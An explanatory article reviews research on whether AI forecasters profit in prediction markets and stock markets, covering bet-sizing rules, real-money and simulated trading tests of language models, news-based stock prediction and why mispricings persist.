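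Being right often is an even poorer guide to profit. A trader who pays 96 cents for contracts that pay out $1 95% of the time is right 19 times in 20 and loses money, while one who pays 20 cents for contracts that pay out 25% of the time is usually wrong but earns 25% on average. Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego found this pattern in 222 million trades on Polymarket. Ordinary traders picked the winner more often than automated accounts did, according to MyToken's *The House Always Wins*, but they lost money because they bought later and at worse prices. Quantpedia's summary of the study, *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, says their correct predictions were already priced in. It describes the automated accounts as acting more like market makers, who post offers to buy and to sell and earn the difference.

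The same problem can arise in training. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether the price of Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. Training made its predictions more accurate but lowered its trading returns. It rewarded correct labels regardless of how far the price moved, so a model could learn to be right on quiet days and wrong on the few days when large moves had the most effect on returns.

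### A rule for turning forecasts into bets

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how to size bets so that beating the price guarantees a profit on average. Under their rule,

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss

The score gap is how much better the forecast scores than the price. Divergence is how far apart the forecast and the price are. Liquidity loss is the extra cost a trader pays because their own buying pushes the price up.

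For the Brier score, the rule is to hold contracts in proportion to the forecast minus the price, and to sell wherever that difference is negative. Let p be the forecast, q the price and t the true probability, each a list with one number per outcome. Before any liquidity loss, holding 2(p − q) contracts earns on average

2(p − q) · (t − q) = (|t − q|² − |t − p|²) + |p − q|²

The left side multiplies the number of contracts by how much each is underpriced, then adds the results across outcomes. On the right, the first bracket is the score gap, which is positive when the forecast is closer to the truth than the price is. The last term is the divergence, which is never negative.

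Gu and colleagues compare this rule with Kelly betting, a popular method that makes a trader's money grow as fast as possible in the long run if the forecast is exactly right. On a yes/no contract, Kelly stakes (p − q) / (1 − q) of the trader's money, so a 70% forecast at a price of 60 cents calls for a quarter of it. With several outcomes, it amounts to dividing the money in proportion to the forecast. In their example, a trader with 1 dollar faces three possible outcomes:

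| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True chance | Kelly: contracts | Kelly: profit | Proportional rule: contracts | Proportional rule: profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.8 | −0.56 | −0.32 | +0.224 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 0 | +0.44 | 0 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.4 | +0.28 | −0.12 | −0.084 |
| Total | | | | | −0.28 | | +0.14 |

Both the forecast and the price are very inaccurate, since each gives the most likely outcome 10% or less. The forecast has a slightly lower Brier score, 0.918 against 0.980. Kelly still loses 28 cents, because it spends 64 cents on an outcome priced above its forecast probability. The proportional rule gains 14 cents, of which 6.2 come from the score gap and 7.8 from the divergence.

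Kelly betting loses in this example because the price was the better forecast on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The forecast gave 4% to the outcome that happens 80% of the time, while the price implied 10%. In the long run, a Kelly bettor's money grows at a rate equal to the forecast's lead over the price on this score. Gu and colleagues prove that each proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts, has a matching betting method that guarantees a profit to everyone who beats the price on that score, and that essentially no other method does. A trader who wants this guarantee has to choose a measure of accuracy and use the betting method that matches it.

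Because of the divergence term, a forecaster can also profit while being less accurate than the price. If a contract costs 50 cents and has a 60% chance of paying $1, a forecast of 90% is three times as far from the true probability as the price is. Buying still earns 10 cents a contract on average, because the forecaster is right that the contract is underpriced.

The theorem guarantees a positive average, which may be tiny, and doesn't limit losses along the way. It also applies only to traders who beat the price, and nobody can be sure in advance that they will.

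### Which models beat the price

Gu and colleagues then applied the rule to 94,453 forecasts from 18 AI forecasters, counting different prompts for the same model separately. Each forecaster covered at least 600 resolved events on Kalshi and Polymarket. Five beat the price by a statistically significant margin at the 95% level, compared with fewer than one expected by chance if none had a real edge. The table shows those five and two of the others, with returns in dollars per $100 staked. The letters mark different prompts.

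| AI forecaster | Lead over the price (quadratic score) | Return from score gap | Return from divergence | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) | +0.0039 | +8.7 | +19.2 | +27.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 | +10.2 | +15.8 | +25.9 |
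| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.0339 | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 |

This is the best evidence so far that general-purpose models can beat real-money prices. It also suggests the ability is recent. In the team's separate test of 12 older models, only Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 made money, and the other ten lost 4% to 13%. GPT-5.2 lost money even though it was better calibrated than Gemini 3. The two profitable models rarely disagreed much with the price, and when they did, they were about as reliable as when they disagreed slightly. Seven of the losing models picked the right side more than half the time when their forecasts were close to the price, but less than 30% of the time when their forecasts were about 50 points away.

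The returns in the table are simulated on the assumption that bets never move the price, which is least realistic where the profits look largest. In January 2026, for example, Kalshi's price implied a 98% chance of more than 2 inches of rain in Dallas that month. Gemini 3's forecast was 22%, based on a finding that only 0.48 inches had fallen by 23 January. The winning contract cost 5 cents, for a return of 1,900%. But Kalshi's prices also implied that more than 3 inches was likelier than more than 2 inches, which is impossible. Gu and colleagues suggest thin trading or slow updating as the cause. A trader might find only a few contracts for sale at such a price.

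Returns depended heavily on the betting rule. Equal-sized bets on every contract would have earned the five leading forecasters only about 2% to 9%. Many models lost all their money under Kelly betting, but that comparison is unfair because the bets in the test sometimes exceeded a model's whole bankroll, with the rest borrowed. A correct Kelly bet on a yes/no contract never exceeds the bankroll.

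Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, found that sizing bets by disagreement can also lead to heavy losses. They replayed 58 trades based on archived forecasts from their own system, Raven-Agent. Staking 10 dollars on each trade lost 10.7%, and staking in proportion to the disagreement lost 55.5%. Raven-Agent's full procedure earned 15.9% with the same forecasts. It rejected 16 of the trades for reasons such as low confidence or poor liquidity and sized the rest at a quarter of the Kelly amount.

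Two things explain much of the conflict with Gu and colleagues. First, Raven-Agent's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time, so its largest disagreements with the market were mostly mistakes. Second, Wang and colleagues bet dollars in proportion to the disagreement, whereas Gu's rule sets the number of contracts that way, which puts much less money into cheap long shots. The 15.9% gain comes from 42 trades under rules the team designed itself, so it is weak evidence for those rules.

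### Bets with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices, could search the web, and decided what to buy or sell. All six lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades and lost 25.9%, while Grok 4.1 Fast made only 129 and lost 30.8%, so overtrading cannot be the whole explanation. Models that did more research did no better. The same six lost only 1.1% on average during a month on Polymarket, where they could search for their own markets, but they traded much less there and one never traded.

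Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.5% in that test. A few weeks later, in April and May, Gu and colleagues used it in a 26-day pilot on Kalshi that turned $200 into $360.67, a gain of 80.3%. In the pilot, the model supplied only probabilities. Software calculated the bets from the Brier rule and adjusted them every two hours as forecasts and prices changed.

A few trades produced most of that gain. Without the three best and three worst, the return falls to 24.2%. The researchers also chose conditions that suited the model. They skipped contracts on whether a public figure would mention a given topic, which language models forecast badly, and stopped trading three hours before each event resolved. They also dropped a contract on the month's top AI model because its terms did not name a ranking, a decision outside the rules they had fixed in advance. Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm, which has an interest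 in showing that skilled traders can profit on its exchange.

The pilot shows that the rule can work despite real fees and spreads, but 26 days is too short to tell whether it will keep working. In *Prediction Arena*, an early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on its 26th day but finished down 20%.

### How much an edge can earn

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a start-up founder's claim that an AI forecaster turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The company sells forecasting, so the claim needs more evidence than the founder's word. The founder said the system could not repeat the result because it had already taken the easy money on Kalshi, and rivals with similar systems were competing for what remained.

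This answer makes sense even if the $2 million is exaggerated. If correcting a typical mispriced contract earns $500, one contract can multiply $35 more than tenfold, but doubling $2 million takes 4,000 contracts. Even Gu's tiny pilot ran into this limit. Only 236 of its 396 orders were filled, partly because few people were selling at the prices it offered. An AI forecaster's advantage over a skilled person may therefore come mostly from volume. A person might need hours to find and research one opportunity worth a few thousand dollars, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

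Fees also stop traders before they have fully corrected a price. Suppose a contract has a 70% chance of paying and its price is rising from 60 cents as an informed trader buys. At 68.5 cents the Kalshi fee is about 1.5 cents, so the next contract costs 70 cents in total and the trader stops. The price stays 1.5 cents too low, and anyone with an edge smaller than the fee has no reason to trade.

Limits on how much each trader can bet leave larger errors in market prices. PredictIt, an older US exchange, capped each trader at $850 per contract. At 60 cents a share, that buys 1,416 shares, so a trader who knows the true chance is 70% can expect to earn at most $142 before fees. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared daily forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election using Brier scores, where lower is better. PredictIt scored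 0.219. Four markets without such a cap, including Kalshi and Polymarket, scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

The comparison rests on a single event that Donald Trump won, so any forecaster who leaned towards him looks good. Someone who gave him a 53% chance every day would score 0.219, and someone who gave him about 59% would score 0.166. Data on who bet on what are stronger evidence for the effect of caps. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats placed 36%. Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap stopped profit-seeking traders from betting enough to outweigh people who bet on the candidate they liked.

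### Whether profitable trades correct prices

Skilled traders win much of their money from people who bet carelessly. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people buy too many YES contracts in markets that mostly resolve NO. Market makers' profits from this habit cover their losses to better-informed traders. On Polymarket, 0.1% of 1.6 million accounts took 67% of all profits, and more than 70% of accounts lost money, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis described by the newsletter Fintech Brain Food.

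Taking money from careless bettors can still correct a price. If they bid a contract up from 10 cents to 14 when the event's true chance is 10%, an informed trader who keeps selling until the price is back near 10 cents profits and corrects the error with the same trades. But a trader can profit without correcting the price if they are too small to move it, or if they earn the gap between buying and selling prices regardless of whether either is right.

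Gemini 3 made one of its best trades just before the pilot, on a Kalshi contract about whether the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, so most traders expected the level to fall. Gemini 3 found that the official count is taken on Friday mornings and that the first contracts for the release had been awarded only that Friday, too late to affect the count. It bought 81 contracts at 12 cents each, for less than $10 in total. The next day the official figure came out unchanged, the price jumped to 87 cents, and Gemini 3 sold for a gain of $60.75. The forecast was excellent and rested on public facts, but the price rose because of the published figure, not because of Gemini 3's trade.

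Larger traders probably keep prices accurate. In Kalshi's 2024 election markets, Crane and Strumpf found that people who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and earned the lowest returns. Those who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume, leaned towards Trump and earned the highest returns. Prices were less accurate in small markets. Kalshi's 24 contracts on individual House races drew less than $250,000 in total, and their Brier score was 0.241, against 0.192 for the polling site FiveThirtyEight (lower is better). Anyone who trusted FiveThirtyEight's model could have made money, but nobody traded enough to bring prices close to its forecasts.

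Pricing errors can also last when nobody has a reason to look for them. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports that Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect 60 days later. An AI that can check thousands of small markets at low cost is well suited to finding such errors, although the profit from each one may not cover the cost of the search.

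### Markets made up of AI agents

As more AI forecasters trade, they will increasingly trade with one another. Galanis tested whether AI agents can combine their knowledge this way. In each experimental market, three agents traded a contract that paid 1 or 0. No agent had enough private information to determine the answer alone, but the three together did. An automated market maker took every trade, so no agent had to wait for a buyer or seller. In theory, rational agents should infer one another's information from their trades and push the price to the correct answer.

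Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets at four levels of difficulty. At the two easiest levels, the typical market ended with almost 100% on the correct answer. At the third level it ended at 73%, and at the hardest 50%, which is no better than chance. The hardest level resembles a puzzle in which children can see whether other children's faces are dirty but can't see their own, and must work out from the others' behavior whether theirs is dirty. Solving it takes several steps of reasoning about what others know about what others know. People in similar experiments usually manage about two steps.

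Letting the agents send messages, trade for longer or read about earlier markets' results did not significantly improve the typical outcome. Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These newer models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. There, the older models had often been confidently wrong, while the newer ones tended to settle near 50%, a less dangerous failure. More capable agents earned more, but each agent's profit fell as the group's average ability rose, which fits the founder's complaint about rivals on Kalshi.

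Three agents that each hold different private information are a poor model of Kalshi, where most AI forecasters search the same web. That difference probably makes prices worse. Galanis cites a study by Page and Siemroth (2021) of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. AI forecasters that read public sources are therefore trading on information that prices already mostly reflect. They can still catch what other readers overlook, as with the oil reserve, but they cannot add facts that only a few people know and have not written down.

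## How machine predictions fare in the stock market

Unlike Kalshi's smaller contracts, the US stock market has a great deal of money and thousands of professionals looking for mispriced shares. A prediction about a share price often earns nothing there, either because investors ignored the information behind the forecast or because they had already traded on it. The forecaster can't tell which from the returns alone.

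Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and overnight news makes them worth $110. If investors miss the significance of the news, the price stays near $100 until the company reports its results months later. If they grasp it, the price opens at $110 the next morning. A forecaster who understands the news but has no money to trade earns nothing either way, but anyone who relies on the price in the meantime is misled only if investors missed the news.

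When a correct forecast doesn't move a stock's price, investors may have ignored the information, or the price may already have reflected it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by checking whether the forecast predicts later price changes. It does so only in the first case, because the price eventually adjusts to the information investors ignored.

### Reading the news

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could predict share price movements from news headlines. The paper's latest version, from October 2025, uses about 159,000 pairings of a headline with one of 4,123 US companies between October 2021 and May 2024. The GPT-4 model they used was trained on text up to September 2021, so it could not have memorised what the shares did next. They asked it whether each headline was good, bad or uncertain news for the company's short-term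 share price. A simulated portfolio then bought shares in the companies with good news and sold short those with bad news.

GPT-4 could reason about who gains from an event. In December 2023 the insurer Cigna abandoned its attempt to buy its rival Humana and announced a large purchase of its own shares. A commercial sentiment tool scored the headline as good for Humana, but GPT-4 scored it as bad because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

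Most of the headlines came out while the market was closed. By the time it opened, companies with good news had risen by 1.27% on average and those with bad news had fallen by 1.79%. A portfolio that held the right positions the evening before would have gained 3.06% a day and made money on 93.3% of days. Investors who read the news when everyone else did could not have earned this, because opening prices already reflected the reaction GPT-4 predicted.

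Prices then kept drifting the same way. Buying at the opening and selling at the close gained a further 0.34% a day on average before costs, and made money on 58% of days. The next day added 0.19%, and there was no detectable effect after that. Bad news accounted for 0.26 of the 0.34 percentage points. The drift was much larger in small companies, where a one-step improvement in GPT-4's verdict predicted a gain of 0.49%, compared with 0.09% in other companies. Among the largest third of companies, prices did not drift after bad news.

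Prices responded faster to some types of news than to others. The table shows how far prices moved in the direction GPT-4 predicted, first immediately and then over the following trading session.

| Type of news | Immediate move | Later move | Share of the move that came late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings and revenue | 3.37% | −0.05% (not significant) | None |
| Clinical trial results | 3.09% | −0.11% (not significant) | None |
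| Strategic partnerships | 0.93% | 0.04% (not significant) | None detectable |
| Healthcare conference presentations | 1.04% | 0.34% | 25% |
| Share dealing by company insiders | 0.71% | 0.26% | 27% |
| Dividends | 0.46% | 0.22% | 33% |

Forecasts about earnings reports made no money because investors had already priced in the news, but forecasts about insider dealing could have made some because investors had partly overlooked it. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors are slow to react to news that takes more interpretation, and GPT-4's lead over the weaker GPT-3.5 was largest for insider dealing and healthcare conferences. Dividends don't fit this explanation, because GPT-3.5 interpreted dividend news almost as well as GPT-4 did, yet a third of the price move still came late.

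Language models are worse at reading numbers. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them for the following week. Over 1,283 such contests, it favoured stocks that had recently risen, but those stocks tended to fall back, so the stocks it ranked higher tended to do worse. Several attempts to correct this bias with better instructions reduced it by about 30% at most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same bias when they forecast the whole market. Investors who consult different models could therefore make the same mistake and push prices further from the right value.

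### What is left after costs

Before costs, the headline portfolio turned $1 into about $8 over the 32 months. It had to replace almost all its holdings every day, on both the buying and the selling side, so its daily trades came to about 190% of its value. If each purchase and later sale costs 0.10% in total, the portfolio pays 0.19% a day, more than half of its 0.34% daily gain. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that it still more than doubled the money at that cost. At 0.20%, it lost money because its daily costs of 0.38% exceeded its gain.

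The researchers conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could profit. Even that may be too optimistic, because the assumed cost covers commissions and the effect of the portfolio's own trades on prices, but not the fee for borrowing shares to sell short. Short sales brought in most of the profit.

Machine learning forecasts face the same problem. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (Hu, Rohrer and Zhang, 2026) studies how closely US mutual funds follow the signals of a neural network given almost all the public information about each stock. It cites Avramov and colleagues (2023), who found that such signals are short-lived, come largely from stocks that are hard to arbitrage, and are expensive to trade. Much of the apparent profit is therefore hard to collect, and, as with Palm, a price can stay wrong even when many people know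 it is wrong. Mutual funds also often have rules that limit how far they may depart from their benchmarks, even when the manager believes the signal.

The headline portfolio's returns also fell over time. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility, and a figure above 1 over many years is very good. Before costs, the portfolio's ratio was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang see this as suggestive evidence that investors had begun using language models themselves, which made prices reflect news faster.

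The timing only partly supports this explanation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the ratio had fallen by almost half before most investors had a capable language model, although some asset managers began using generative AI during 2022. The GPT-4 version in the test dates from March 2023, so nobody could have used it to earn the returns of 2021 and 2022. The 2021 figure also covers only three months. The later fall, from 2.33 to 1.22, fits the explanation better.

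Their theoretical model explains why success would erode the profit. It has attentive investors, who understand news quickly, and inattentive ones, who at first understand only part of it. As in De Long and colleagues' model, noise traders make it risky for the attentive investors to correct the price on their own. The price after the news is therefore a weighted average of what the two groups believe the stock is worth.

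Suppose good news should raise a stock's price by 3%, but inattentive investors recognize only 1% while attentive investors recognize all of it. If the two groups have equal weight, the price rises by 2% at once and by another 1% later. A language model that values the news at 2.4% is useful because it correctly indicates that the price is still too low. A weaker model that values it at 1.5% would wrongly suggest selling, which is why Lopez-Lira and Tang find that trading on models below a minimum quality earns nothing. If all the inattentive investors adopt the better model, the price rises at once by 2.7%, the average of 3% and 2.4%. The price is then more accurate, but it is also above the model's estimate, so the model no longer identifies the stock as worth buying.

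### Patterns that investors have read about

Investors were learning from published predictions long before language models existed. Systematically Biased's *Computers, AI, and Return Predictability* describes the best-known study, in which McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed portfolios built on 97 variables that academic papers had found to predict share returns. Returns were 26% lower after the period the original paper studied, and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned 7.4% after the study period and 4.2% after publication.

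The initial fall in returns, before publication, probably mostly reflects luck in the original results, since researchers try thousands of variables and publish those that worked. Traders who read the papers are the most likely cause of the further fall after publication. If so, their trades moved the information into prices, which left less profit for later investors. The 42% of the return that survived doesn't prove that investors missed profits, because the figures ignore trading costs.

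Publication may not be the only reason trading strategies weakened. Cheap computing and better data arrived at about the same time, and many strategies weakened in the early 2000s, including pairs trading, which means buying the cheaper of two similar stocks and selling the other. *Systematically Biased* also cites Chen and Dim, who built 136,000 portfolios by searching accounting and market data by brute force. The performance of these portfolios also declined around 2004, although presumably few investors had read about them in a journal.

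*Profitability of Machine Learning Models in Forecasting the S&P 500 Index* reports a similar decline for the market as a whole. It tested fifteen types of model that forecast the next day's movement from past trading data. The best earned up to 24% a year above normal returns in 1970–1987, but only 9% in 1988–2024. Both figures are before costs and come from the best of the fifteen, so they overstate what an investor choosing a model in advance would have earned. Investors in the 1970s also lacked most of these methods and the computers to run them.

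### Public information left out of prices

Other evidence suggests that investors neglected public information for decades. Walsh (2025), in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, reports that Ed deHaan, Suzie Noh, Chanseok Lee and Miao Liu built an "AI analyst" that learned how 170 public variables, from credit ratings to the tone of company filings, had related to later share returns. According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), the AI analyst was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the researchers retrained it each year on all the data then available.

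The researchers then gave the model the actual holdings of about 3,300 US mutual funds in every quarter from 1990 to 2020. The model sorted stocks into ten groups by expected performance and replaced weak holdings with similar stocks from better groups, keeping each fund's size and general character. It moved money from especially bad holdings into an index fund. At the end of each quarter, the researchers reset the portfolio to the manager's real holdings and repeated the process.

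The managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The AI analyst's changes added another $17.1 million a quarter, and the AI beat 93% of managers over their careers. It relied mostly on simple variables, such as company size and the dollar value of shares traded, which it combined in complicated ways.

DeHaan and colleagues interpret the $17.1 million as a minimum estimate of what it costs a fund to turn public data into good stock picks, reasoning that managers would have paid for the work if it had cost less. This cost is the fee in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. However, the average fund collected only $3.6 million a quarter in fees, and the extra returns would have gone to its clients. A manager might therefore have declined to spend even $5 million to earn clients an extra $17.1 million.

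Trading costs could also explain part of the gap. The AI analyst changed about half of each portfolio every quarter, and Walsh doesn't estimate what that would cost. Company size and trading volume are good predictors of a stock's trading costs, so some of the gain may compensate for those costs. The experiment also applies a modern method to the market as far back as 1990. Random forests came into use only in the 2000s, and the researchers chose their variables after decades of research on what predicts returns.

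The AI analyst's trades were simulated, so they moved no prices. The experiment is good evidence that prices failed to reflect information for a long time, but it cannot show how quickly real trading would have made prices reflect it. Noh expects much of the advantage to disappear if every investor used such a tool.

### AI traders against human traders

*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses that competition mathematically. In its model, people and AI systems repeatedly trade one asset. Each person receives a private, imperfect signal of the asset's value. The AI traders receive no signal and learn by trial and error how much to buy or sell at each price, repeating whatever earned the most. Noise traders buy and sell at random.

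Naive human traders use their own signals correctly but don't realise that the price also contains information about what others know. Sophisticated ones learn from both their signals and the price. The AI traders learn only from the price, so they do well only when it is informative.

The most sophisticated people always earn more than the AI traders. Whether the naive ones do depends on how much noise there is. Let σ_z be the standard deviation of the noise traders' demand, σ_v that of the asset's value, and γ the cost of trading. Let ψ be the number of human traders and ψ_c the number who are naive. If

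σ_z > ψσ_v / 2γ

there is so much noise that the price teaches the AI traders too little, and even naive people beat them. The AI traders can beat the naive people if

σ_z < ψ_cσ_v / 2γ

but only when people's signals are neither very accurate nor very inaccurate. If the signals are very accurate, people do better by using them directly than the AI traders do by reading them second-hand from the price. If the signals are poor, the price contains little worth learning. In the authors' numerical example, 40% of traders are AI systems, 30% are naive people and 30% are sophisticated people, and γ and σ_v are both 1. Naive people then win whenever σ_z is above 0.3, and the window for AI is guaranteed to exist only when it is below 0.15.

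The claim that the best people always win is partly built into this setup. Dou and colleagues remove any advantage AI systems might have in gathering information, to study learning from prices alone. An AI forecaster that reads thousands of company filings has its own signal, so it resembles the model's human traders more than its AI traders.

In one study, AI traders that begin with different settings all converge on the same strategy because they learn from the same prices. As their number grows, each one's profit falls towards zero. Forecasters that read the same public documents with similar models probably face the same crowding.

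In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) simulated a market in which returns were partly predictable and large trades moved the price. Their AI traders learned roughly the right behaviour but did worse than an ideal trader who knew exactly how the market worked.

Huang and You (2026) find that when fund managers adopt AI, stock prices become more informative about near-term earnings and less informative about long-term performance. They reason that a manager who correctly forecasts next quarter's earnings can profit quickly, while one who correctly forecasts earnings two years ahead is exposed to many unrelated shocks before profiting. If AI makes short-term research cheaper, managers have a reason to shift their attention to it from long-term research.

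### FutureSearch's year in the market

FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, used its AI forecaster to predict the revenue, profit margins and payouts to shareholders of every company in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, as far ahead as 2035. In *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, FutureSearch puts the cost of one complete analysis at $10,000 or more and estimates that human experts would need at least 1,000 hours to do the same work.

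The company tested the forecasts with a paper portfolio, which used no real money. From 5 August 2025 it bought the most undervalued company in each industry and sold short the half that looked worst, putting equal amounts into the purchases and the short sales. FutureSearch (2026) reports that by 10 August 2026 the portfolio had gained 27.5%, compared with 23.5% for the S&P 500. The 51 companies it bought rose 39.8%, more than the index, and the 231 it sold short rose 12.3%, less than the index.

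Astral Codex Ten describes a meeting with an unnamed forecaster who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one meant to earn the same whether the market rises or falls. FutureSearch's portfolio gained about 25% in total, but beat the index by only 4 percentage points. It was also not fully market-neutral, since it typically moved about half as much as the market.

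After allowing for that exposure, FutureSearch calculates an excess return of 10.9% a year. The part of the portfolio's volatility that the market does not explain is about

√(14.5² − (0.51 × 13.3)²) ≈ 13%

a year, where 14.5% is the portfolio's volatility, 13.3% the market's, and 0.51 the portfolio's exposure to it. The margin of error after one year is therefore larger than the excess return. A portfolio chosen without any skill would do this well about one year in five.

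The result also changed quickly. In May 2026 the company reported that the portfolio had gained 26.6%, against 16.9% for the index, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an excess return of 21% a year. Over roughly the next three months the portfolio gained less than 1% while the index gained more than 5%. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio fell to 1.45, slightly below the index's 1.51. These figures exclude commissions and the cost of borrowing 231 companies' shares, which would reduce the portfolio's return further. They also exclude dividends, which could change the result in either direction.

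FutureSearch cannot lengthen the record by testing its method on earlier decades. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* explains that a language model has already been trained on what happened before its cutoff, and that an older model with an earlier cutoff would be a much worse forecaster. For recent events, the company stores 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question at the time it asks, so its AI forecaster can later research the question without access to the answer. This works for events a few months away, but not for profits in 2035. The portfolio also comes from a single day's forecasts, so its 282 positions amount to much less than 282 independent tests.

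FutureSearch sold the forecasts to the public from 8 August to 2 September 2025, so other investors could have traded on them. If the excess return was not luck, most did not, and prices came to reflect the information only over the following months. If it was luck, investors may have been right to ignore the forecasts. A year of share prices is not enough to tell which is true, and most of the forecast profits are still years away.

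## Forecasts with distant payoffs, or none a trader can collect

A trader with money and a correct forecast may still leave a wrong price alone if the contract takes years to pay. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and the trader correctly believes it has a 60% chance of paying $1. If it settles tomorrow, the expected gain of 10 cents is a 20% return. If it settles in five years, the same gain amounts to 3.7% a year. A government bond yielding 4% would turn 50 cents into nearly 61 cents in that time, without the risk. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, uses these prices to introduce the long-horizon problem, in which traders avoid distant contracts and so few people correct their prices.

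### Why distant prices drift towards 50%

The cost of waiting also pushes prices in a predictable direction. *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) attributes this to the different amounts of money the two sides must commit.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens within a year trades at 20 cents. A trader who thinks it is worth 22 cents expects to gain 10% by buying it. A trader who thinks it is worth 18 cents can bet against the event by buying the opposite contract for 80 cents, but expects to gain only 2.5%. If both could earn 4% in a savings account, only the first will trade, so the price rises above the traders' average estimate. The reverse happens at 80 cents. As a result, market prices make unlikely events look likelier than traders think they are, and likely events less likely.

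Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out how large an error can survive. If the price is p and traders need their money to grow by a factor b before the contract settles, nobody trades whose estimate lies between

1 − (1 − p)b and pb

At a price of 80 cents, with b at 1.1, that range runs from 78% to 88%, so nobody would buy even if every trader believed the event had an 87% chance.

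They then checked 1,787 markets, with more than 500,000 trades, on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. Contracts trading at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. The bias was larger when a market had more than 100 days left. It was worst in political markets, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%, and slight in other markets.

Waiting is probably only part of the cause. The 1,787 markets form only 597 independent groups, because some contracts, such as those on George W. Bush's re-election, depended on the same event. The model also implies that nobody should pay more than 95 cents for a contract a year from settlement when savings accounts pay 5%, yet people did. Burgi, Deng and Whelan, who studied Kalshi, found that modest disagreement among traders and a small tendency to overestimate small probabilities are enough to produce the same pattern.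 A shortage of early information is a weaker explanation, because prices can be well calibrated even when traders know little.

Page and Clemen also asked whether anyone could have profited from the bias. Buying every contract priced above 50 cents and betting against every contract priced below it returned 9.55% on average in the later half of their data. A trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing.

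That is a high rate, but a good trader may well have one. Page and Clemen point out that someone who earns 2% per trade and can make five trades before a long-term contract settles gives up more than 10% by holding it. An AI system that can profit from hundreds of contracts settling next week has even less reason to lock up money until 2031, however good its forecast for that year is.

### Paying traders to wait

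Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest traders' money while they wait. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In early 2026 Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. At 4%, the five-year contract in the first example would return about 7% a year, which is more than a government bond but less than the roughly 10% that US shares have averaged.

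The interest is worth less than it sounds, because exchanges calculate it on the position's current value. If a trader pays $500 for 1,000 contracts and the price halves, the interest halves too. A trader who loses the bet still loses the whole stake. Intrade also paid interest on balances above $20,000, but the prices of its long-dated contracts were still biased.

When Maresca wrote in February 2026, too few long contracts had begun and ended under the new rules to measure the rules' effect, so he simulated it. He ran 400 markets, each with ten traders played by the language model GPT-5.2, and gave each trader $10,000. The event in each market had a true probability of either 5% or 95%. The traders did not know which, but each saw 200 random draws at that probability. They traded for ten rounds and could put spare cash into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one averaging 10%. Markets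 settled in either four days or two years, and positions either earned interest or did not.

| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in final price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
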